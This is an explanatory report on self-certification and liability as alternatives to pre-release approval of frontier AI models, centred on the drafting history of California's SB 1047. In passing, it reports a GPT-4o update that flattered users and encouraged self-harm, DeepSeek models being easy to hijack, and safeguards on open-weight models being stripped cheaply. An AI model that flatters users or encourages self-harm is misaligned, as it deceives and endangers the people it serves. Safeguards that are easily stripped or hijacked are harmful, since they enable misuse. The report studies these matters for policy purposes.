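# Self-certification backed by liability as a substitute for pre-release approval of AI models

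## What self-certification replaces, and what it consists of

Under self-certification, the maker of a product decides whether it meets a legal standard, documents that decision, and may then sell the product without an authority's approval. If the decision was careless or the documents are false, the maker is liable for fines or damages. Carmakers in the United States certify their vehicles this way. Since 2024, legislators in several US states and in the European Union have written versions of self-certification into bills and laws on the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models.

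An AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training on text and other data. Releasing a model means letting people outside the company use it. Legislators are concerned with rare and very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid's software. The US state laws call this catastrophic risk, defined roughly as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The EU's AI Act uses a looser term, systemic risk, for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

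### Approval, self-certification or the ordinary courts

Before a developer releases an AI model, a government can require its own approval, require the developer to certify that the model is safe, or impose no special requirement and leave anyone who is harmed to sue.

Pre-release approval is the familiar system for medicines. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) takes the US Food and Drug Administration as its template and identifies two core powers. The regulator makes the firm run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Each power strengthens the other. A firm that needs approval runs the tests the regulator wants, usually more than it would have chosen, because the regulator's standard is higher than its own. A firm with other products in development also has reason to behave well, since the same officials will judge those too.

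*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers approval requirements for AI models before training, before publication of the weights and before access through a company's servers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a version in which a regulator dissatisfied with a model's test results could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before approving its release.

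Pre-release approval lets an authority stop a dangerous model before it hurts anyone, but the authority has to understand what it is reviewing, and developers have to wait for its decision. Drug regulators review an identifiable product with well-studied risks, such as liver damage, and firms can hardly hide their trials. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet. Anyone who alters a model can change its risks, so it is unclear when an altered model counts as a new product. Nobody can assign probabilities to most of the feared harms. AI oversight also has far fewer staff than bank oversight, for which US agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. Carpenter and Ezell present these problems as obstacles that policy might remove, and expressly not as proof that approval cannot work.

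The United States has no approval statute for AI models, though in 2026 it has come close to approval in practice. A June 2 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to show the government their most cyber-capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and disclaims any mandatory license. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that major developers may decline. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models. Later that month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).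 Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…*, treats this as de facto licensing under a framework the government had still not published in October.

The argument for self-certification is that developers hold much of the relevant expertise and have access to the model for months before anyone else does. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, adds that governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those that wait may leave the public exposed. Letting companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while officials check the claims, is meant to produce the knowledge needed for better rules. This approach depends on the developer's honesty and solvency. A company under commercial pressure has a strong incentive to interpret an ambiguous test result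 favorably, and the threat of damages does little to deter a company that could never pay them, which lawyers call a judgment-proof defendant.

Relying on ordinary lawsuits costs least at the outset because there is no agency to staff and there are no forms to file. But it does nothing until someone is hurt, and the injured person then has to prove a case against a company that holds nearly all the evidence.

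Governments usually mix these approaches. Carpenter and Ezell note that approval and lawsuits coexist in many industries. Private organizations can also do the check before release. The think tank Third Way wants mandatory vetting by either the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, or a private independent verification organization (IVO). Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would make private certification optional and reward it with a safe harbor, which is protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse.

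### What a court can do to a developer

Suppose a criminal uses a newly released model to write software that shuts down a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer. Under the ordinary rule, negligence, the hospital must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. The failure is hard to show because the developer has the test results. Causation is hard to show because the criminal chose to carry out the attack, and other companies may have modified the model after its release. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that the opacity of AI systems and the number of firms behind each one put claimants at a systematic disadvantage.

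Under strict liability, the developer pays if its product caused the harm, however careful it was, although in product cases the claimant usually still has to show a defect. The hospital must still prove causation, so some reformers want courts to presume a defect unless the developer disproves it. Tran reads the EU's revised Product Liability Directive as a step in that direction. Which of the two rules makes companies more careful is a question in the economics of deterrence.

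Negligence and strict liability apply after harm occurs, but civil penalties and injunctions can apply earlier. A civil penalty is a sum that a company pays to the state for breaking a rule. It requires no criminal conviction and, if the statute is written that way, no victim. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, such as an order to keep a model off the market until the developer finishes its tests. Pre-harm enforcement consists of penalties and injunctions that are available before anyone is hurt.

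It also matters who may sue. A statute creates a private right of action when it lets private parties sue over violations. Without one, enforcement is left to a public official. In US states this is usually the attorney general, who has a limited budget and other priorities. The hospital could still sue for ordinary negligence, but not merely because the developer broke the AI statute.

### The four parts of a self-certification regime

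Laws on self-certification vary widely in wording, but four parts are enough to compare them: the assertion, the standard, the record and the consequence.

Self-certification schemes differ in what the developer must assert. The most demanding require a safety determination, the developer's own recorded conclusion that a model is safe enough to train, use or release. The least demanding require only a statement that the developer has a safety plan and follows it. Whether a safety determination is correct depends on how a poorly understood system will behave when strangers use it, so even an honest developer can get it wrong. Whether a company ran the tests it promised to run is a fact about its own conduct, which an investigator can check against emails and logs. The weaker assertion is therefore easier to enforce, but a developer can comply fully by following a feeble plan.

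The legal standard sets how good the developer's grounds for certifying a model must be. Reasonable care, borrowed from negligence law, requires the precautions a reasonable developer would take. Reasonable assurance requires good grounds for confidence that the model does not pose an unreasonable risk. A company might run every test common in its industry, get an unclear answer on whether the model helps with pathogens, and release it anyway. It would have a fair defense under reasonable care, since its peers would have done as much, but a weaker one under reasonable assurance, because an unclear answer is a poor basis for confidence. A statute can also hold the developer only to its own published promises.

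The record is the set of documents a developer writes for the public or for a regulator. Two documents recur in the AI laws. A frontier AI framework describes in general how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. A transparency report accompanies a particular new model and, for large developers, summarizes its risk assessments. Some regimes add files that only a regulator sees. The record is important evidence in any later case, because a court deciding years later what a developer knew on release day needs something written before the problem arose. Publication also lets outsiders compare the document with the model, and a false statement in it may itself be an offense.

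The consequence is what follows if the developer's assertion was untrue, and it should differ for mistakes and lies. A developer that tested carefully but missed something made a mistake, while one that hid a bad result lied. A legislature can punish the lie without waiting to see whether the model harms anyone. The usual consequence of an honest mistake is damages, if a court finds the developer careless and it has the money to pay. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which reviews proposals for AI systems that obey the law, reports the view that damages and penalties imposed afterward will often be inadequate where the stakes are high and violations are hard to detect.

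### Training compute as a threshold

Almost nobody wants a two-person start-up to file safety determinations, so the laws need a threshold for which models they cover. Most base it on training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^25 operations.

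That figure is the EU's threshold, above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The usual American threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats any such threshold as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. Nobody can measure dangerousness directly, but compute is easy to count, developers can estimate it before training, and more of it generally yields a more capable model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) favors compute thresholds but still calls them imprecise.

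A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated quickly, so a rule written for a handful of models may end up covering dozens. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that pace it grows tenfold, the gap between the European and American thresholds, in about 20 months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of public models in April 2025 at about 30 above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 (range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (range 45 to 148).

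The compute threshold can also miss risky models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that DeepSeek's models fell below 10^26, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) would avoid this problem by regulating large developers as companies, whatever the size of a given model. The threshold also relies on developers to report the compute figures that determine whether they have to certify anything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical means of verifying those figures in the regimes it examined.

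### Hosted access and open weights

How a developer releases a model matters as much as how large it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) ranks release options by how much access they give. Near the restrictive end, people can use a model only through an app. At more open levels, their software can send it requests through an interface called an API, and some developers let customers adjust the model that way. In all these cases, the weights stay on machines run by the developer or its cloud provider. At the most open levels, anyone can download the weights and run the model themselves, which makes it an open-weight model.

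A developer that hosts its model can still control it after release. It can watch for abuse, slow or cut off suspicious users, repair safeguards, or withdraw the model (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

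A developer can withdraw a hosted model very quickly. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order on its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026. That same day, it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both for every customer. Anthropic objected to the order but said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a clear statutory process. AP reported that by July 1, Fable 5 was widely available again and Mythos 5 was back for selected US organizations.

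*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese groups Concordia AI and Z.AI, describes the benefits of open weights at length: outsiders can audit the model, researchers can study its insides, and a hospital can run it without sending patient data anywhere. It also stresses that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterward or track what people do with the copies. A mistaken certificate for a hosted model can still be corrected if someone notices the mistake before serious harm occurs, but publishing weights cannot be undone, whether the developer or a government agency made the decision.

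## California's SB 1047 as first drafted: a safety determination under penalty of perjury

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), on February 7, 2024. Its early drafts centered on a demanding safety determination, in which the developer itself concluded that its model lacked certain catastrophic capabilities and certified this to the state under penalty of perjury. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1, but an Assembly committee removed the determination in June. Legislators later changed the legal standard to reasonable care, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

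### What the developer had to conclude

The bill applied to "covered models," which the California Legislature's April 8 version defined as models trained with more than 10^26 operations, plus any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many. By June 5, legislators had replaced the second test with a requirement that the computing power cost more than $100 million. The bill was aimed at the next generation of models. Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the largest existing ones had used only about 10^25 operations, according to the committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

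A model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to cause any of several disasters that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. They also included $500 million in damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human, and other threats of comparable severity. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data).

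A developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later modifications, including further training, connection to new tools and the removal of safeguards.

On April 16, legislators retitled the bill the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) and renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption." They also made it optional, so a developer no longer had to decide whether it could make the determination and could instead accept the full set of duties. The California Legislature's June 5 version changed the standard to reasonable assurance, but explicitly not full or practical certainty, that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to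 one.

### From the first decision to the annual certificate

A developer could claim the exemption before training began by comparing the planned model with an existing one. The planned model had to score lower on all the relevant benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and have no greater general capability. The existing model had to be exempt, or fall below the size threshold and manifestly lack hazardous capabilities. The developer also had to take account of industry best practice and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. It then sent a certificate explaining its reasons to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and could start training without waiting for a reply.

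The exemption lifted most of the bill's duties, though developers of exempt models still had to report safety incidents.

A developer without the exemption could still train its model if it first took precautions. It had to protect the weights against theft by sophisticated attackers and be able to shut the model down promptly. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, put senior staff in charge of it and give the Division a copy. The protocol had to specify the tests the developer would run and the results that would justify an exemption, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer could not train the model if, despite these precautions, there was an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, would use a hazardous capability to cause one of the listed disasters.

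Once training ended, the developer ran those tests. If the results supported an exemption, it had to send the Division a second certificate with its methods and results within 90 days, and no more than 30 days after the model's public release. The state might therefore not learn the basis for the exemption until a month after release.

A model that did not qualify could still go on sale. The developer needed reasonable safeguards to stop people from using the model, or a modified version of it, to cause one of the disasters, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Every year, its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a certificate of compliance describing the model's actual or possible hazardous capabilities, the test results, and the risk that the protocol would prove inadequate. The April 8 draft applied the penalty of perjury only to the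 certificate filed before training. The April 16 draft extended it to the other two.

The Frontier Model Division would have been part of the state's Department of Technology. It would have reviewed the annual certificates, published summaries, issued guidance and advised the attorney general on possible violations, and it could have charged developers fees to cover its costs. It would have had no power to approve or block a model, or to audit developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, told the Senate committee that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework" and asked for audits by the Division or by independent firms.

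The attorney general would enforce the bill. A court could impose a civil penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. The June draft based these percentages on the market price of the computing power alone, and exempted violations before 2026. In the early drafts, the attorney general could seek a penalty before any harm occurred, but a court could order a model deleted only after actual harm or in the face of an imminent threat to public safety.

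### When an honest determination was wrong

A developer might claim the exemption before training and then find that the finished model was more capable than it had forecast. If the error was in good faith, the developer still counted as compliant so long as it reported the error to the Division within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the duties it had skipped.

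The 30 days ran from the end of training, not from the discovery of the mistake, so a developer that found an unexpected capability in the sixth week after training had already missed the deadline. This mattered because dangerous capabilities can come to light slowly, as users and researchers try things the developer did not.

Missing the deadline did not automatically put a developer in violation. It also mattered whether its exemption had been unreasonable, meaning that the developer had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk or a reasonably foreseeable weakness in its tests. The drafts defined "reasonably foreseeable" quite narrowly. A problem qualified only if another developer of a comparable model, NIST, the Division, or a standards or testing body cited by NIST or the Division had identified it before the model's release. A developer with an unreasonable exemption owed all the duties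 it had avoided.

Under this arrangement, another developer's discovery counted even if that developer had kept it secret, so a company could in principle be faulted for missing something it could not have known. The drafts also did not specify what should happen when a developer discovered an unforeseeable capability after the deadline. The Senate Judiciary Committee noticed a tension between forgiving good-faith errors and refusing to excuse unreasonable ones. The April 16 draft resolved it by providing that a good-faith error reported on time was not unreasonable.

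### Would a mistake have meant prison?

Critics seized on the word "perjury." The startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software," according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). Some critics made the more extreme claim that the Frontier Model Division would have police powers and could jail people for doing AI research.

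None of this matches the bill's text. The Division could not arrest or prosecute anyone. Brookings pointed out that perjury in California requires a person to willfully state as true something they know to be false. Wiener replied to Y Combinator that "good faith mistakes are not perjury," and that neither harm caused by a model nor a wrong prediction about its performance would be perjury.

The certificates mixed facts with judgments, and perjury would have applied differently to each. An executive who reported that a model had not helped with a pathogen, when the logs showed that it had, would have been lying about a fact. An executive who reported the results correctly but drew too optimistic a conclusion would have committed perjury only if a prosecutor could show that the executive did not believe that conclusion. Brookings noted that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges, and even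 more rarely win convictions, because this is very hard to prove.

A more modest worry was that an ambitious prosecutor might use the provision against an honest developer. Brookings mentioned this concern but also thought that deliberate lies about catastrophic risks might deserve criminal punishment. In August, legislators replaced perjury with the state's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Brookings doubted that this would make much difference. If that is right, the threat of prison had added little deterrence while giving the bill's opponents their most memorable argument.

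### A developer slightly behind the frontier

A hypothetical company, Beacon, plans to train a model in 2026 using 1.5 × 10^26 operations, at a market price of $120 million. The model is covered under the June 5 draft because both numbers are above the thresholds. A larger competitor has already released a model trained with twice as much compute, and Beacon expects its own model to do slightly worse on every benchmark.

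Beacon's options depend largely on what the competitor did. If the competitor tested its model, found nothing hazardous and claimed the exemption, Beacon can rely on the comparison, file a certificate with its forecast and train its own model without a safety protocol. But if the competitor found a hazardous capability and released the model with safeguards, Beacon cannot use that model for the comparison. Unless another suitable model exists, Beacon has to write a protocol, secure the weights, train its model and then test it.

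Suppose Beacon claims the exemption, but its finished model is better at programming than the competitor's. The exemption required the model to score lower on all relevant benchmarks, so the forecast was wrong. Beacon reports the error two weeks later, stops running the model, puts the missing precautions in place and tests for hazardous capabilities. If it finds none, it can claim the exemption again based on its own results. The mistake delays Beacon but doesn't lead to a penalty.

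If Beacon instead keeps quiet and releases the model, it loses the protection for good-faith errors and risks a penalty of up to $12 million, 10% of the compute cost. Its first certificate would still not be perjury, because the person who signed it believed the forecast, but a new certificate repeating the forecast after the test scores came in could be.

The drafts did not address what would happen to Beacon if the competitor's exemption later proved wrong. Several developers could have relied on the same faulty evaluation.

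### The objections

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of industry associations, called the procedure a catch-22. It argued that a developer had to test a model to know whether it was safe, but could not train the model until it had made the determination. The Senate Judiciary Committee answered that the bill only required developers to decide whether they could make the determination. It expected that most could not do so before training, and that they would then take the precautions and train anyway. The committee was right about the text, and the April 16 amendment made this clearer by changing "shall" to "may." The Chamber repeated the objection in June in almost the same words.

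The objection that nobody can prove a negative was more serious. If a test finds no dangerous capability, the capability may be absent, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Researchers at Caltech called the confidence they thought the bill demanded "virtually impossible." Brookings replied that the bill by then required only reasonable assurance and expressly did not require certainty. That is a good answer to the claim that developers had to guarantee safety, but it is less persuasive as a defense of the spring drafts, which required developers to reasonably exclude even the possibility that a model might come close to a hazardous capability.

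Having to account for other people's modifications made the task even harder. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June 18 hearing, noted that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked specifications. OpenAI's documentation suggested that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, 65 million times fewer. The committee was considering a rule that would leave the original developer responsible until someone else's fine-tuning reached nearly a third of the original training compute. It was not clear to the committee that any developer could guarantee safety across that range.

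The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but argued that a developer could hardly tell from preliminary testing whether a cyberattack would cause $500 million in damage or somewhat less. It wanted developers to assess and reduce the risk regardless of the expected damage.

Developers of open-weight models mostly objected to the shutdown requirement. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, said this "kill switch" would kill open-source AI, because developers cannot shut down downloaded copies. The April wording was unclear because it covered computers in the custody or control of "a person" without specifying which person. The June 5 draft narrowed this to the original developer and the operators of computing clusters. The Assembly committee then limited the requirement to copies, modified or unmodified, that the developer controlled. Brookings still found the resulting text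 somewhat ambiguous, and legislators removed the ambiguity in August.

The duty to prevent misuse was a bigger obstacle to open release than the shutdown requirement. Brookings cited evidence that a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that published the weights of a model it knew had a hazardous capability would therefore have struggled to show that its safeguards were reasonable. A developer with a valid exemption did not need those safeguards, so the exemption was the most practical way to release an open-weight model.

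A mistake would also have done the most damage when a developer had published its weights. If the developer then discovered an error and reported it on day 29, it could return to compliance by no longer running its own copy, but everyone else's copies would keep working.

### Why the Assembly committee removed the exemption

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave two reasons for abolishing the exemption. It thought that asking developers to assess a model before it existed was confusing, and quoted the Chamber of Commerce's catch-22 argument in support. It also thought the exemption contradicted the bill's premise, because if models above a certain size were inherently risky, it made little sense to excuse some of them entirely.

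The first reason was weak, because developers could already train without an exemption and test afterward. The second was better, though the same analysis acknowledged that models trained with 10^26 operations might "end up being completely harmless." To address that possibility, the committee let the Frontier Model Division adjust the compute threshold from 2027. Until then, developers would have the full set of duties for every covered model.

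The amendments, which appeared in the June 20 version according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), kept self-certification but changed what the developer certified. Every developer of a covered model now had to write a protocol, assess the model's risks and put safeguards in place. It then had to certify, still under penalty of perjury, that it had complied with the law. The first certificate was due within 30 days of release, and later ones were due annually. The annual certificate also had to explain how the signing officer had checked that it was true.

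The committee also added a requirement that, from 2028, a developer get a certificate from an accredited private auditor before using or releasing a covered model. A five-member board would supervise the Division, which would move to the state's Government Operations Agency. The committee replaced the instruction to "refrain" from releasing an unreasonably risky model with a plain prohibition, because it worried that "refrain" only required a developer to try. Legislators dropped the Division in August, leaving the board with a smaller role.

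Some of the bill's supporters regretted the loss of the exemption. They expected most of the first models above 10^26 operations to be harmless, and had seen the exemption as a way to spare them. A company behind the frontier, like Beacon, could have relied on a stronger model that someone else had already tested. Without the exemption, it had to write its own protocol and do its own assessment, which cost more. These supporters thought the extra work made nobody safer, because a model that truly qualified for the exemption posed no hazard.

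That argument assumes developers would have claimed the exemption honestly and correctly. Under the old procedure, a company that wrongly claimed it before training could have skipped the security measures, the protocol and the tests that might have revealed the mistake. The amended bill made Beacon pay for those precautions whether or not its forecast was correct, so they would be in place if it was wrong.

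## SB 1047 as passed: from reasonable assurance to reasonable care

On August 15, 2024, the Assembly Appropriations Committee amended SB 1047 again. According to Tech Policy Press, the amendments changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care," replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, and removed much of the attorney general's power to seek civil penalties before anyone was hurt. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate passed it the next day.

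Developers would still have certified themselves. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that went to the governor, required a senior officer to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of a model's release and every year after that. Nobody outside the company had to approve the release. The June text would have required a private auditor's certificate before a model's release, starting in 2028. The August text moved the start of audits up to 2026 but made them annual reviews, which could come after the release.

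### The operative words

The June text, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed with its analysis, called for a written safety protocol that "provides reasonable assurance that the developer will not produce a covered model" posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Critical harm" was the bill's term for the mass-casualty and $500 million disasters it was meant to prevent. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) still described this standard in July. The version that passed required the protocol to set out measures that would fulfill the developer's "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a covered model" posing such a risk.

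The testing clause changed in the same way. The June version of the bill required the protocol to name tests and results good enough to give reasonable assurance that the model posed no unreasonable risk. The August version required it to describe a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether the model posed one.

Legislators left one important clause outside the new standard. It still barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it did not mention care. But legislators softened its wording. In June the clause covered an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable" a critical harm, and by August the risk had to be that it "will cause or materially enable" one.

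### Assurance in auditing and nuclear safety

"Reasonable assurance" is best known as an auditing term. Auditors give an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement. Auditing standards describe reasonable assurance as a high but not absolute level of assurance, which the auditor reaches by gathering enough evidence to make the chance of a wrong opinion acceptably low. If the evidence is missing, perhaps because a fire destroyed the records, the auditor cannot give a clean opinion, even if the client is honest and everyone did their best.

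The phrase "reasonable assurance" also appears in nuclear regulation. Before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a reactor to operate, it must find reasonable assurance that the plant can run without endangering public health and safety. The applicant has to make that case. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection of the public requires, though it may for protection beyond that level.

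In both fields, the company has to persuade somebody other than itself. Under the June text of SB 1047, a developer would have had to persuade only itself until 2028, and an accredited auditor as well from then on. The bill did not require certainty for "reasonable assurance", but it did not define the phrase further. Courts would have had to decide how far below certainty a developer could go, with no earlier AI cases to work from.

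### Care in negligence

Reasonable care has a much longer history. California's Civil Code generally holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, a rule the Senate Judiciary Committee included in its summary of existing law. A court compares what the defendant did with what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation.

Lawyers often explain that comparison with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who fails to take those precautions is negligent if B is less than P × L. Economists usually apply the Hand formula to one precaution at a time, comparing its cost with the expected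 harm it would prevent.

The attorney general would have been the plaintiff under either version of SB 1047, and a civil plaintiff normally has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. The two versions differed in what the state would have had to show. To prove a lack of reasonable care, it would have had to identify something the developer failed to do and persuade the court that a reasonable developer would have done it. To prove a lack of reasonable assurance, it could have argued from the developer's own test file that the evidence did not justify the developer's conclusion, without identifying a missing precaution. In practice, the assurance standard would have shifted the work of producing evidence to the developer.

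### What the two standards would have required of Beacon

Take Beacon again, the invented developer whose model cost $120 million in computing power. Suppose its finished model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, and that $50 million of extra safeguards would halve that chance. The expected harm is $10 million, so the safeguards would reduce it by $5 million. Under the Hand formula, Beacon can skip them because they cost more than the expected harm they would prevent.

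If the chance is 1 in 50, the expected harm is $200 million and the same safeguards save $100 million, so reasonable care requires them. The safeguards' cost equals the expected savings when the chance is 1 in 100.

| Chance of the disaster | Expected harm | Saved by the $50 million safeguards | Does the Hand formula demand them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $5 million | No |
| 1 in 100 | $100 million | $50 million | Break-even |
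| 1 in 50 | $200 million | $100 million | Yes |

If the chance of a $10 billion disaster is 1 in 1,000, whether Beacon has reasonable assurance depends on what makes a risk unreasonable. A court that followed the nuclear cases would ask whether that chance is acceptable at all, regardless of what the safeguards cost. A court that balanced costs and benefits would probably reach the same answer under reasonable assurance as under reasonable care, provided that Beacon knew the probability.

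Beacon doesn't know the true figure. Suppose its experts think there is a 90% chance that it is 1 in 1,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 50. The average is 2.9 in 1,000, which makes the safeguards worth $14.5 million. That is still far below their cost, so reasonable care does not require them. But Beacon can hardly claim good grounds for confidence when its own experts see a 1-in-10 chance that the model is 20 times as dangerous as they hope.

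Suppose a further test could settle which figure is right. There is a 10% chance that it would reveal the higher risk, in which case Beacon would buy the safeguards, and they would prevent $50 million more in expected harm than they cost. The test is therefore worth up to $5 million, and the Hand formula requires Beacon to run it if it costs less than that. So a developer could be negligent for failing to investigate a danger it was not yet obliged to fix.

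This arithmetic depends on the experts' 90%, which is a guess because nobody has records of past AI disasters from which to calculate it. One expert witness could defend 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in 20, and the formula would give opposite answers. Hand conceded in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that his factors could rarely be quantified. Under California's standard jury instruction on negligence, jurors use no formula and consider what a reasonably careful person would do.

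Even with reliable probabilities, the formula is questionable because it treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 billion as equal to a certain loss of $10 million. That may be fair for a company that could insure against the loss, but it's harder to defend when the loss is thousands of lives and no one could compensate the families.

In *Guide to SB 1047*, a long defense of the amended bill, the blogger thezvi accepted the vagueness of "reasonable" because he thought the alternatives were worse. The state could write a checklist, leave the decision to a panel of experts or impose strict liability. He argued that a developer that disliked the word "reasonable" would like those options even less.

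### Anthropic's case against pre-harm enforcement

Anthropic, which was developing models the bill might soon have covered, proposed many of the August changes. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. It mainly asked them to replace most pre-harm enforcement with what it called deterrence. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible if they caused a catastrophe, rather than decide which precautions they must take.

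The letter mainly argued that AI safety was still a subject of original research. In a mature industry, officials know what good practice looks like and can enforce it, but in AI, the letter warned, they could easily choose the wrong tests and lock the industry into them. Anthropic cited its own experience. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting the company's safety policy, and found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

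Under Anthropic's proposal, the attorney general could act before any harm occurred if a company had no protocol, failed to implement its protocol or made materially false statements about it. The state could also act against an imminent catastrophic risk. The disagreement was therefore limited to companies that honestly publish an inadequate protocol and follow it fully. Anthropic wanted the state to act against those companies only if a catastrophe had happened or was imminent.

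If the protocol turned out to fall short of best practice in a way that contributed to the catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a criminal had used its model. Anthropic contrasted AI developers with laptop manufacturers, who cannot realistically stop a terrorist from using one of their laptops to plan an attack, whereas developers can in principle train a model to refuse. Anthropic thought developers therefore had a duty to investigate how others might misuse their models and to take reasonable measures against it.

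A commenter in the forum thread *What's the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?* called the passage on deterrence "particularly concerning." Thezvi supported the amended bill but found it "rather scary" to reserve serious fines for cases where large harms had already happened.

Part of Anthropic's letter supports these critics. Anthropic recommended deterrence partly because honest skeptics of catastrophic risk could accept it, since they would be free to ignore dangers they didn't believe in, "at their own peril." But a skeptical developer would also endanger other people, who would have no say in the decision. Anthropic also wrote that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks. It expected liability to correct that, which assumes that the prospect of a lawsuit over an unprecedented disaster would persuade a developer to spend money on prevention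 now.

Anthropic had a good point about the limits of what officials know. An agency writing rules in advance has to guess which dangers are real, while a court ruling after a disaster knows which danger was real and can examine what the developer did about it. But the court has this knowledge only because the disaster happened, which is a terrible way to learn about the worst harms.

### How the protocol would have counted in court

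Anthropic also asked for a clause making the quality of a company's protocol a factor in deciding whether it had used reasonable care. The California Legislature adopted a fuller version, with four considerations that were to be "relevant but not conclusive." A court would look at:

- the quality of the protocol
- how faithfully the developer had followed it
- how it compared, on paper and in practice, with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models
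- how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented and managed the risks

The Assembly committee's June text had already directed the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions on much the same considerations, but the state's Judicial Council could adopt or ignore those instructions. The August amendments put the considerations into the statute.

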